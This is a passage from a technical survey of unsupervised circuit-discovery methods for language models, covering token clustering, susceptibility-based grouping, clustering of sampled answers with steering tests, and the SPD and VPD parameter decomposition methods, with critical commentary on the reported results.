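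For the first four kinds of record, the researchers applied spectral clustering to 8,192 tokens. For gradients, they clustered 100,000 tokens by compressing each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection and using k-means, which avoids comparing every pair of tokens. They then estimated how much each feature affected the log-probability of the next token and averaged the estimates over each cluster. Ordinary text has no contrast prompts, so they used zeros as the replacement values, although zeros can give misleading results in language models. The pipeline produced thousands of circuits, which anyone can browse online.

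Two of the published examples show why the second step is useful. One group contained sequences such as "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Step 3" followed by "Step 4". Its circuit included general features that move from one number or letter to the next, and narrow features for particular patterns. One narrow feature detects that "A" came before "3" earlier in the text and carries the "3" forward when "A" appears again. The general features can then turn the "3" into "4".

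In the other group, the next word was always "to" before a verb. The circuit contained one mechanism for words that "to" can directly follow, as in "They were excited to", and another for objects that come between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". Both mechanisms affected the output in the last layer but were partly separate before that.

Each group looked like a single behaviour until the researchers examined the circuits. A group formed from internal records may therefore contain more than one mechanism, and averaging over the group can hide this, as it does with prompts for a named task. The transfer tests described earlier would help here. Marks and colleagues leave open how to evaluate these groups and circuits, so the thousands of circuits are best treated as leads to investigate.

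### The negative result on GPT-2 small

In a LessWrong post, David Udell and his collaborators describe trying to replicate an "unsupervised circuit discovery algorithm" on GPT-2 small. They tested only the circuit-finding step from Marks and colleagues' work, on single prompts. They did not group any text, so their result is not evidence against the clustering.

They scored each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss, a simpler estimate than integrated gradients. As a check, they ran the method on the text "Copyright (C", and it recovered a chain of features for words beginning with C that they had already found with the slower approach in *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*.

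They then asked whether the circuits explained the model's predictions. The table shows the single most important feature for each of five prompts.

| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing brackets and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Various surnames for a Michael |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
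| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Computer code |

The researchers judged that the feature matched the prediction in only two cases, the closing bracket and "question". Among the strongest inputs to each of those two features, they found two features they could not interpret and one for casual exclamations. The graph did not explain why the model predicted a closing bracket or "question".

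This is a useful warning that readable features don't necessarily form a readable circuit. But five prompts are very few, and several features can together produce a prediction that none produces alone. For instance, the surname feature may narrow the options while others select "Jordan". Attribution graphs also fail on many prompts, so a few failures are unsurprising.

Udell and his collaborators blame autoencoders that each describe only one place in the model, and suggest that cross-layer transcoders would do better. This is plausible, but they did not try transcoders on the same prompts. Their experiment also can't show whether averaging over a group of similar predictions would give a clearer or more confusing circuit.

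### Grouping text by how attention heads respond

A newer method needs neither a dictionary of features nor a comparison of full gradients. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, record how strongly each attention head would respond if a particular token in its context became slightly more common in the data. They estimate this susceptibility from many slightly altered copies of the model:

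$$\chi^{C}_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\bigl[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\bigr].$$

Here $w$ is one altered set of weights, $\phi_C$ is a quantity measured for head $C$, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token $y$ after text $x$, and $L$ is the average loss. A large value, positive or negative, means that the head's quantity tends to change with the loss on that token. Each token's record has one number per head.

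Gordon and colleagues calculated these records for 780,000 tokens from 13 parts of the Pile, using Pythia-14M. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for sets with few links to the outside. Their algorithm doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and it rejects sets without a clear boundary, so it need not place every token in a group. It found 510 groups, which often separated different uses of the same token:

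| Token | Uses that fall into different groups |
|---|---|
| * | Multiplication; marking text as italic |
| ( | Opening a function's arguments; labelling an option in a list |
| 00 | Minutes in a time; part of a hexadecimal number |

Some groups also contained different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. A language model labelled the groups, and the researchers reviewed the labels. For most groups in a random sample of 30, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

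Gordon and colleagues found a matching autoencoder feature in Pythia-70M for 50.8% of the groups. This suggests that the two approaches detect some of the same patterns, although the comparison is loose because the features came from a different model. The original groups also remained fairly distinct in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But searching for new groups in the larger models produced only 241 to 358, even though larger models presumably respond to more patterns. The researchers suggest that sampling becomes harder and the distances noisier as models grow.

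*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined the standard version of this sampling technique in Pythia-1B, using it to measure a related quantity. Under the usual settings, the sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. If this also happens when researchers calculate susceptibilities, the records partly describe models that behave differently from the trained one. It would help to check that the altered copies still make the same predictions as the trained model. Even then, a group shows that several heads respond similarly to some text, and an analyst would still have to find and test a circuit.

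### Comparing attribution graphs across prompts

Attribution graphs could provide richer records because they include both features and the connections between them. An analyst could build a graph for every token in a large body of text and group the tokens whose graphs are similar. Recent studies have tried parts of this, but much of the work on clustering attribution graphs groups the features inside the graphs rather than the graphs themselves, which saves people from grouping features by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does this, and *ADAG* (2026) sorts the features from a whole dataset of questions about capitals into 64 groups and describes them automatically. Rai et al. and Franco et al. group prompts by their circuits, but only within tasks that the researchers chose.

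*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) comes closer to an open-ended search, though it ranks graphs instead of grouping them. The researchers used Gemma-2-2B to build graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was. They reviewed ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the text "the highway begins to follow the North" activated many features for rivers, although it had not mentioned water. The model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead, but "North Fork" is a common river name, so the features could also reflect that association. The low yield is hard to interpret because nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs.

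Two graphs can differ even when the model is doing much the same thing, which makes it harder to group texts by computation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models come to represent concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using 100 prompts for each. The graphs shared a core set of features, which appeared 6 to 21 times more often than random features, but varied outside that core. The analyst had to name the concept first, so this was not an unsupervised search. Still, the result suggests that comparing graphs by their most influential features would work better than requiring whole graphs to match. Feature splitting could still make similar computations look different. Merging closely related features before comparing the graphs might help, but it could also erase differences between mechanisms.

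## Grouping a model's possible answers to one prompt

The methods in the previous section compare a model's predictions on many texts. An analyst can also keep the prompt fixed and compare the model's possible answers. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can lead to hundreds of answers. Grouping these answers by meaning may put answers that rely on different mechanisms together and separate answers that share most of a mechanism.

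Cho and colleagues therefore group a model's answers by both their meaning and the internal features that contributed to them. They call this distribution-level feature discovery because it covers the whole distribution of answers. An analyst can then choose an interesting group and trace its circuit with one of the target-conditioned methods.

### Two vectors for each answer

The method samples up to 500 distinct answers to a prompt, each at most 20 tokens long, and calculates two vectors for each one.

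The first vector represents the answer's meaning. To compute it, the method runs a separate model, EmbeddingGemma, on the prompt and answer together and averages that model's internal vectors over the answer's tokens. Answers with similar meanings should get similar vectors.

The second vector records how features in the prompt affected the answer. The features come from transcoders, the same auxiliary networks that attribution graphs use. For feature $j$ and an answer of $T$ tokens, the entry is

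$$a[j]=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_j\,\frac{\partial \tilde\ell_t}{\partial h_j},$$

where $h_j$ is the feature's activation and $\tilde\ell_t$ is the logit of the answer's token $t$ minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Suppose the model completes the Mary and John sentence with "his friend Mary", and a feature at "Mary" in the prompt adds 0 to the logit of "his", 0.3 to "friend" and 3 to "Mary". Its entry is the average, 1.1. The same feature at a different position in the prompt gets a separate entry, so the vector also records where in the prompt each effect came from.

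The vector includes only features in the prompt, although later tokens also depend on what the model has already written. Cho and colleagues measured this dependence in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The answer's earlier tokens became about as influential as the prompt around the 25th token and more influential by the 30th. The prompt still has more influence in answers of 20 tokens, but the method would miss much of what shapes longer answers.

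Each answer also has a weight, which is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. This keeps long answers from counting for almost nothing, but it overstates how common they are. If the tokens in "his friend Mary" have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the answer has a probability of 0.016 but a weight of 0.25. The one-token answer "Mary", with a probability of 0.5, is about 31 times as likely but has only twice the weight. A group's total weight is therefore not an estimate of how often the model gives that kind of answer.

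### How the method chooses the number of groups

Putting every answer into one group is simple but hides the differences between them, while giving each answer its own group summarises nothing. The method looks for a compromise by minimising

$$H+\beta\bigl[\gamma D_{\text{meaning}}+(1-\gamma)D_{\text{attribution}}\bigr],\qquad H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is group $k$'s share of the total weight. The entropy $H$ is zero for a single group and rises as the weight spreads over more groups. Each distortion $D$ is the average distance between an answer's vector and the centre of its group. For meaning, this is the squared distance from the group's mean. For attributions, it is the sum of the absolute differences from the group's median, which a few extreme values affect less.

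This approach is called rate–distortion clustering, after a theory of data compression. The rate is the amount of information needed to record which group each answer belongs to, and the distortion is the error from replacing each answer with its group's centre.

The analyst controls two settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. A higher $\beta$ penalises distortion more heavily, which produces more, smaller groups. $\gamma$ sets the weight of meaning relative to the attributions, from 0 (attributions only) to 1 (meaning only).

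A group should split when the weighted fall in distortion is larger than the rise in entropy. If a group with share $p$ divides into fractions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, the entropy rises by

$$p\,\bigl[-\alpha\ln\alpha-(1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)\bigr].$$

For a group with a share of 0.4 that divides in half, the cost is $0.4\times0.693=0.277$. Suppose the division would lower the meaning distortion by 0.05 and the attribution distortion by 0.6. Whether the group splits depends on the settings:

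| $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Weighted fall in distortion | Does the group split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.6=0.325$ | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.25\times0.05+0.25\times0.6=0.1625$ | No |
| 1 | 0.9 | $0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.6=0.105$ | No |

Halving $\beta$ halves both weights, so the benefit of the division no longer outweighs its penalty. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9 also prevents the division, because the two halves differ mostly in their attributions.

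The removal rule applies the same comparison in reverse. If a group with a share of 0.05 joins one with a share of 0.35, the entropy falls by 0.151. The method removes the smaller group if the merge adds less than 0.151 to the weighted distortion.

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Put all the answers into one group.
2. Assign each answer to a group, favouring groups that are close to it and groups that are large.
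3. Recalculate the centres.
4. Try dividing each group in two, and keep the division if it passes the split rule.
5. Remove any group that meets the removal rule and reassign its answers.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the total changes by less than 0.1%.

$\beta$ largely determines the number of groups, which the analyst doesn't set directly. The total can't increase between rounds, so the procedure eventually converges, though not necessarily to the best possible grouping.

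### Five hundred answers about a song

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and 300 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of questions with more than one reasonable interpretation. The researchers sampled 500 answers to each.

One question was "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'" The song is "One of Us", a 1995 hit for Joan Osborne, but the model named many other artists. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.5, the method found three groups:

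- answers that named a solo artist, such as Gloria Gaynor, and put the song title in bold
- answers that named a band and described it, such as the Highwaymen and their members
- plainer answers that named an artist, such as Dusty Springfield, without putting the title in bold

The artists varied widely within each group, so the groups reflected the style of the answer more than the artist it named. Raising $\beta$ to 0.75 gave five groups, and the answers about bands split into those that listed the members and those that described the genre, for example by calling the Temptations a Motown group. Raising $\beta$ to 1 gave nine groups.

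Style probably mattered so much for two reasons. First, the method averages effects over the whole answer, while an artist's name takes up only a few of its tokens. In a 20-token answer, a feature that adds 4 to the logit of one token gets an entry of 0.2, while a feature that adds only 0.5 to the logit of each of ten tokens gets 0.25. Features that affect the wording throughout can therefore outweigh a feature that determines the name.

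The other reason is that attribution distances are much larger than meaning distances, so a $\gamma$ of 0.5 does not give the two equal influence. Across the 300 questions, with $\beta$ at 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.5, the average distortion was 0.18 for meaning and 9.15 for attributions, so attributions made up 98% of the combined figure. Even with $\gamma$ at 0.9, they made up 89%. An analyst who wants groups that differ in meaning may need to set $\gamma$ very close to 1 or rescale the two distances first.

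Cho and colleagues also compared the 100 most distinctive features of each group. Most groups at the same $\beta$ had overlaps below 0.5 with each other, whereas the group of answers about bands had overlaps of 0.79 and 0.65 with the two groups that replaced it. They conclude that each split separates distinct pathways in the model. But the method formed the groups from these same attributions, so the groups should be expected to differ in them. A large group should also resemble the smaller ones that replace it, because they contain many of the same answers.

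### The comparison with k-means

To check whether both vectors were needed, the researchers ran ordinary k-means clustering on the meaning vectors alone and on the attribution vectors alone. For each result from their method, they chose the number of k-means groups that gave the closest entropy. The table shows the averages with $\beta$ at 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.5.

| Method | Entropy | Meaning distortion | Attribution distortion | Mixed distortion |
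|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint clustering | 1.87 | 0.18 | 9.15 | 4.66 |
| K-means on meaning | 1.83 | 0.13 | 42.07 | 21.10 |
| K-means on attributions | 1.83 | 0.18 | 29.48 | 14.83 |

Joint clustering had the lowest mixed distortion in 94% of the settings. This is weak evidence that its groups are better, because joint clustering minimises mixed distortion as part of its objective and k-means does not.

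The attribution column is stranger, because k-means on attributions only groups similar attribution vectors, yet its attribution distortion is more than three times as high as that of joint clustering. Some of the gap could arise because k-means minimises squared distances from means, while the score uses absolute distances from medians, but this can't explain all of it. With $\beta$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, joint clustering put practically all the answers to each question into one group and had an attribution distortion of 18.85. Dividing a group can't increase its distortion if each part is measured from its own median. K-means on attributions should therefore always score below 18.85, but its lowest score in any setting was 24.74.

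Measuring from means instead of medians can at most double the distortion, to 37.7, but k-means scored up to 45.08. The researchers therefore probably scored the k-means groups on a different scale or with different weights. They do not explain the discrepancy, and until someone does, the large gaps on Qwen3-8B should not count as evidence for joint clustering.

Results on Gemma-3 4B look more plausible. Joint clustering and k-means on attributions had similar scores there, and k-means on attributions had the lower mixed distortion in four of nine settings. Joint clustering beat k-means on meaning in all nine, though sometimes narrowly.

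### Steering the model towards a group

A better test is whether the groups predict what happens when someone changes the model's activations. For each group, Cho and colleagues selected the 5 or 10 prompt features with the largest effects on the group's most central answer. They then changed those features at a range of strengths. At a strength of 1, they doubled the features that favoured the answer and switched off those that worked against it. At −1, they did the opposite.

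They measured the effect on up to ten answers from the same group by summing the answers' average logits, relative to the vocabulary average. If the features matter to the whole group, this score should rise with the steering strength. They compared the results with those for features from a random answer in the same group and for features from the central answer of a group that k-means had formed by meaning alone. The table shows the average change in the score with $\beta$ at 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.5.

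| Steering strength | Central answer, joint group | Random answer, joint group | Central answer, meaning-only group |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.80 | −1.13 | −0.38 |
| −0.5 | −0.63 | −0.45 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.20 | −0.51 |

The first two columns rise steadily, but the last does not. Across all settings, the correlation between steering strength and the change in score was about 0.2 to 0.4 for the central answer, 0.1 to 0.23 for a random answer, and close to zero for the meaning-only groups. Answers with similar meanings therefore often depended on different features of the prompt. Even the highest correlations were modest, so steering had inconsistent effects across groups and questions.

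The researchers chose features whose gradients predicted that they would raise the central answer's logits, so some positive effect is expected. The effect also carried over to other answers, which is more informative. In one case study, the model discussed who had paid for a television programme. Doubling the features from the central answer, which was about a production budget, raised the scores of all the other answers that the researchers tested from that group. Doubling the features from a random member of the group raised the scores of only 70% of them. That random answer described the programme as a spin-off and did not mention money, so the group's members had less in common than its label, "production funding", suggests.

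The results also varied widely between models and datasets. The researchers used 209 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. The table gives the ranges of rank correlations.

| Model and questions | Central answer, joint group | Random answer, joint group | Central answer, meaning-only group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AmbigQA | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.22 | −0.13 to 0.05 |
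| Qwen3-4B, AmbigQA | 0.68 to 0.84 | 0.65 to 0.83 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.30 to 0.53 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | −0.04 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

The first row averages over tests that used only helpful features, only harmful ones, or both. The second row covers only the tests that used both. In those tests, the central answer's range on Qwen3-8B was 0.22 to 0.49. Steering still worked much better on the smaller model.

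On Qwen3-4B, a random answer worked as well as the central one. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between answers in the same group, which shared 93% of their five most important features and 95% of their top ten. This suggests that the groups are consistent and that an analyst could skip finding a central answer. On Qwen3-8B, steering failed on the MMLU questions. Setting the strength to −1 should have lowered the group's score but raised it by 4 to 5 on average.

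The researchers also applied the method to mathematical reasoning with Qwen3-0.6B. They grouped 64 possible versions of each reasoning step and tested whether features from an earlier step could steer the model towards a particular group. The average correlation was only 0.13. The first step had the clearest influence, with a correlation of 0.64 for the second step and 0.27 for the twelfth. Correlations for most other pairs of steps were close to zero.

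None of these tests directly shows that the features are specific to a group. The score compares a group's answers with the average token in the vocabulary, not with other groups' answers, so features that make any sensible answer more likely could pass. The failure of steering with meaning-only groups counts against this possibility, since general features should have made those answers more likely too. A direct test would steer with one group's features and measure the effect on every group's answers. Letting the steered model write new answers would also help, because a change in logits may be too small to change what it writes.

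Cho and colleagues make more cautious claims in their paper than in some of their summaries of it. Their abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, claims "cluster-level causality", and their slides call the groups "causally steerable". In the paper, they claim interventional evidence and acknowledge that successful steering does not show that the chosen features are the only ones that would work.

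### Answers the sampler never produces

Each answer is still a target, but it is picked by a sampler instead of an analyst. The method can therefore find answers nobody expected, but it can't explain answers the sampler doesn't produce.

The sampler draws 32 answers at a time until it has 500 distinct ones or has drawn 6,400 in total. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 0.2% chance of not appearing in 6,400 independent draws. But if most draws give different answers, the sampler will stop soon after 500 draws and could easily miss such an answer.

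Drawing more samples can't recover the answers that nucleus sampling rules out. At each step, the cut-off here keeps only the most likely tokens that together have at least 90% of the probability. In the worst case, it excludes a tenth of the probability at every step, so only about 12% of the 20-token answers the model would give without the cut-off could appear. Removing the cut-off would fix this but would also let in more incoherent answers.

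Even when a rare answer appears, the clustering may hide it. Splitting a group in half adds an entropy penalty of about 1.4 per unit of weight moved. Separating a single answer with a share of 0.002 from a group with a share of 0.4 adds about 6.3 per unit, so the answer has to differ much more from the rest to get its own group. The search for splits also starts by cutting each group into halves of roughly equal weight, which makes it better at finding large subgroups than a few odd answers. An analyst looking for rare behaviour should therefore also read the answers furthest from their group's centre.

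Cho and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The method needs gradients for every token of every answer, which takes a lot of computation when prompts or answers are long. Its results also depend on the quality of the transcoders and of the model that measures meaning, and on a linear estimate of each feature's effect. That estimate covers only direct effects on the answer and leaves out the intermediate steps that an attribution graph would show.

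They also have no reliable way to label the groups. One group can combine several differences, such as the answer, its formatting and how confident it sounds, and the features at its centre are hard to read. Two groups may therefore differ only in formatting, while the model retrieves the answer in the same way for both. An analyst would have to run a transfer test between the two groups' circuits to check whether this is the case.

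## Decomposing a model's weights into parts

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a model's activations using a second network, which may compute things differently from the model. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into pieces. It assumes that a model needs only some of its weights on any given text. The weights that store the capital of France, for example, should make no difference when the model closes a bracket in a line of code. If training can find pieces that add up to the original weights, and each piece matters on only a few inputs, those pieces are good candidates for the model's mechanisms. The analyst supplies a body of text and a training objective but doesn't choose a target behaviour.

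### From APD to SPD

The first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), learned components that were each as large as the whole model. For every input, it used gradients to estimate which components mattered most, kept the top few, and trained them to reproduce the model's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with APD. First, it needs a huge amount of memory, since 10,000 components for a model with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. Second, the analyst has to guess in advance how many components an input needs, and APD recovered the known mechanisms of toy models only within a narrow range of settings. Third, gradient estimates can be badly wrong, as they are for saturated components in edge attribution patching.

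Their own method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), uses much smaller pieces and replaces the gradient estimates with ablations by random amounts. It recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model they tried, including two that were too difficult for APD.

Local loss landscape decomposition is a variant that uses gradients instead of ablations. For each input, it takes the gradient of the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It then learns low-rank directions in weight space, so that a few of them can reconstruct any one input's gradient. Quanta discovery also uses gradients as evidence of which weights a prediction relied on, but it puts each prediction into a single group, whereas here an input can combine several directions. A gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the weights, so this method does not directly test the effect of removing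 a direction entirely.

### How VPD works

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) builds on SPD. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used it to decompose a complete, though small, language model. Four of the eight authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The method has five steps:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called parameter subcomponents.
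2. Train a second network to predict how much each subcomponent matters at each token.
3. Ablate the subcomponents that supposedly don't matter, both by random amounts and by the most damaging amounts that a search can find.
4. Measure how far the output moves from the original model's.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the predictions to reduce this change while marking as few subcomponents as possible as important. Then repeat from step 2.

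The sum in the first step is

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, which multiplies a vector $u_c$ by the dot product of the input with another vector, $v_c$. If $v_c=(0.6,0.8)$ and $u_c=(2,0)$, the input (3, 4) has a dot product of 5 with $v_c$, so the subcomponent outputs (10, 0). A rank-one piece of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to store, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate computations in superposition.

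The second network gives each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. This limits how far the ablation may go. The method multiplies the subcomponent by

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. At 0.7 its multiplier can fall to 0.7, and at 0 it can take any value, including complete removal.

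Training combines five penalties:

| Loss term | What it penalises | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when the $r_c$ are random | The important subcomponents are enough in typical cases |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when a search picks the $r_c$ to do the most damage | They are enough in bad cases too |
| Importance minimality | High importance values | Few subcomponents matter at each token |
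| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that matter on many tokens | Unrelated functions end up in separate subcomponents |
| Weight difference | The gap between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | The pieces add up to the real model |

The fourth term, the frequency penalty, is necessary because a single rank-one matrix can serve two unrelated functions, for example by responding to positive inputs in one context and negative inputs in another. Splitting it in two does not reduce the importance penalty, because one of the halves still matters every time the original did. The frequency penalty multiplies the number of tokens on which a subcomponent matters by the logarithm of one plus that number. One subcomponent that matters on 8 tokens incurs a penalty of $8\log_2 9\approx25.4$, while two that matter on 4 tokens each incur a total of $2\times4\log_2 5\approx18.6$, so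 training favours the split.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that ablating weights avoids having to choose whether to replace activations with zeros, averages or values from contrast prompts. In practice, removing a subcomponent still sets its contribution to zero. Zero is more reasonable here than for an attention head, because training favours subcomponents that can be removed without harm on most inputs. But some subcomponents are active on almost all inputs, and removing one of those has the usual drawbacks of zeroing.

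### Why removing everything at once is not enough

The obvious test would be to remove all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together and check that the output stays the same. Suppose two of them, A and B, contribute +2 and −2 to a logit difference of 3:

| A | B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 3 |
| Off | Off | 3 |
| On | Off | 5 |
| Off | On | 1 |

The model's answer depends on both A and B, as the last two rows show. But removing both together changes nothing, so this test would classify both as unimportant. VPD requires the output to stay the same under every combination of ablations, so it has to mark both as important.

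SPD can't try every combination, so it samples them at random, which reveals some of the problem but understates it. If the multipliers for A and B are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the logit difference changes by 0.67 on average, while the largest possible change is 2. The gap between the average and largest change widens as the number of subcomponents grows, because random errors partly cancel while deliberately chosen ones add up. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial term, a search could find ablations that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

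The strict test also prevents the method from producing artificially narrow subcomponents. Without it, training could replace one general subcomponent with a hundred near-copies, each marked important on a different small set of inputs. With the test, any of the other copies may be left on, and their contributions would add up and make the output wrong.

Backup components can still be missed. If A produces the answer and B takes over only when A is missing, marking only A as important is enough to pass the test, because turning B on or off doesn't change the output while A is present.

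### What the decomposition of a small model contains

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer that they had trained on the Pile. The model has six attention heads per layer and 67 million weights. They left out the weights that encode tokens and produce logits, and decomposed the remaining 28 million, which are in 24 matrices. The method started with 38,912 subcomponents and ended up using about 10,000. On average, 205 of them mattered at each token.

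The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of total training compute the original model had used when it predicted text as well as the decomposed model does.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest ablated by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
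| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 subcomponents therefore leave out much of what the model learned. The decomposition also holds up only against a limited search for damaging ablations. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents still control the output.

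For comparison, the researchers trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. VPD lost less accuracy, for any given number of active units, than transcoders trained in the usual way to imitate each layer separately. But VPD trains on the model's final output, which gives it an advantage in this test. The researchers then trained transcoders on the final output too, giving each one either the original model's activations (clean inputs) or activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows how much the loss rose when each method was tested with the kind of input it was trained on and with the other kind.

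| Method | Same kind of input | Other kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on clean inputs | As little as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on inputs with errors | As little as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders now beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but fail badly under the others, probably because they learned to compensate for particular errors. VPD no longer has the better trade-off between accuracy and number of units, but it has the advantage that its results vary little from test to test.

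The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders. The test was whether a language model could spot the one text in a set that did not activate a given subcomponent or feature. The researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, and VPD scored much worse when they included them.

### Attention spread over several heads

Transcoders only replace MLP layers, so attribution graphs usually treat attention patterns as fixed. VPD decomposes the attention matrices in the same way as any others, and its subcomponents can extend over all the heads in a layer. A head's score for attending from token $d$ to token $s$ then becomes a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

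$$\sum_{c,c'}(v_c^{\top}x_d)\,\bigl(u_c^{\top}R\,u_{c'}\bigr)\,(v_{c'}^{\top}x_s).$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the normalised residual streams at the two tokens, and $R$ encodes the distance between them. The outer factors measure how strongly each token activates its subcomponent, and the middle factor measures how well the two subcomponents match in that head. The model is tiny, and its second layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, so a manageable number of pairs, at most 720, accounts for almost all of any score.

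One query-key pair makes the model attend to the previous few tokens. Both subcomponents matter on more than 96% of tokens, and they match best at short distances in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent in that layer had no clear effect. This is good evidence that the heads share one computation. An analyst labelling heads one at a time would have split it up or credited it to the most obvious head.

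The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which matters on 16% of tokens. This pair directs attention to the most recent boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads. A third behaviour, mostly confined to one head, links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there". It is crude and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. The evidence for these two behaviours comes mainly from the weights and attention scores, without the kind of ablation that supports the first behaviour.

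### How the target came back

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls VPD unsupervised, which is right for the decomposition itself. But the decomposition only lists the model's parts, so an analyst who wants to know how the model produces a particular word still has to find the relevant ones. With about 205 important subcomponents at each token, even a three-word prompt involves hundreds, and most of them help with other predictions.

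Bushnaq and colleagues therefore run a second optimisation for each prompt. They keep the subcomponents fixed and learn new importance values, using a loss that depends only on the probability of one chosen token at one position. This makes the graph target-conditioned. The optimisation can instead preserve the model's whole output at that position, in which case the analyst chooses the position but not the token.

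The surviving subcomponents become the nodes of an attribution graph. The edge from subcomponent $c'$ to subcomponent $c$ has the weight

$$\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\,g_{c'},$$

where $a_c=v_c^{\top}x$ is a subcomponent's activation. The star means that the calculation blocks gradients through all other subcomponents, which leaves only the direct effect. Unlike a graph of transcoder features with frozen attention, this one includes query and key subcomponents, so it can show why a head attended to a token. The edges are still gradient estimates for one prompt, and they can be far too small where attention is saturated.

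The first case study was "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers pruned the graph twice, with and without the adversarial search:

| | Pruned with the search | Pruned without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents in the graph | 150 | 6 |
| Probability of "her" with the rest removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| With the rest ablated by random amounts | 0.999 | 0.969 |
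| With the most damaging ablation found | 0.443 | Below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two readable paths. One uses attention in the last layer to carry forward, to the next token, the information that "princess" is female. The other detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns that can follow it. Ablating the first path's last subcomponent in the original model changed the model's top prediction to "his".

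For "The prince lost his crown", a similar search also returned six subcomponents. The four that carry information forward from "prince" respond to both genders, though more often to men. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only these six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something marks the person as female.

The second case study used the text "< u , v", which the model continues with ">" at a probability of 0.547. The graph had 158 subcomponents, many of them specialised for brackets and other delimiters. Attention in the second layer carries information about the opening bracket to "v", where it helps to trigger a query for opening brackets in the third layer, so the two layers work partly in sequence. Removing the third layer's attention outputs at "v" lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised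 that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, which shows that the model could still predict a closing bracket but could no longer match it to the opening one.

### Does this discredit other circuits?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue from these graphs that the same problem probably affects any method that selects parts of a network by masking the rest without an adversarial search. That would include the methods used to find a large share of published circuits.

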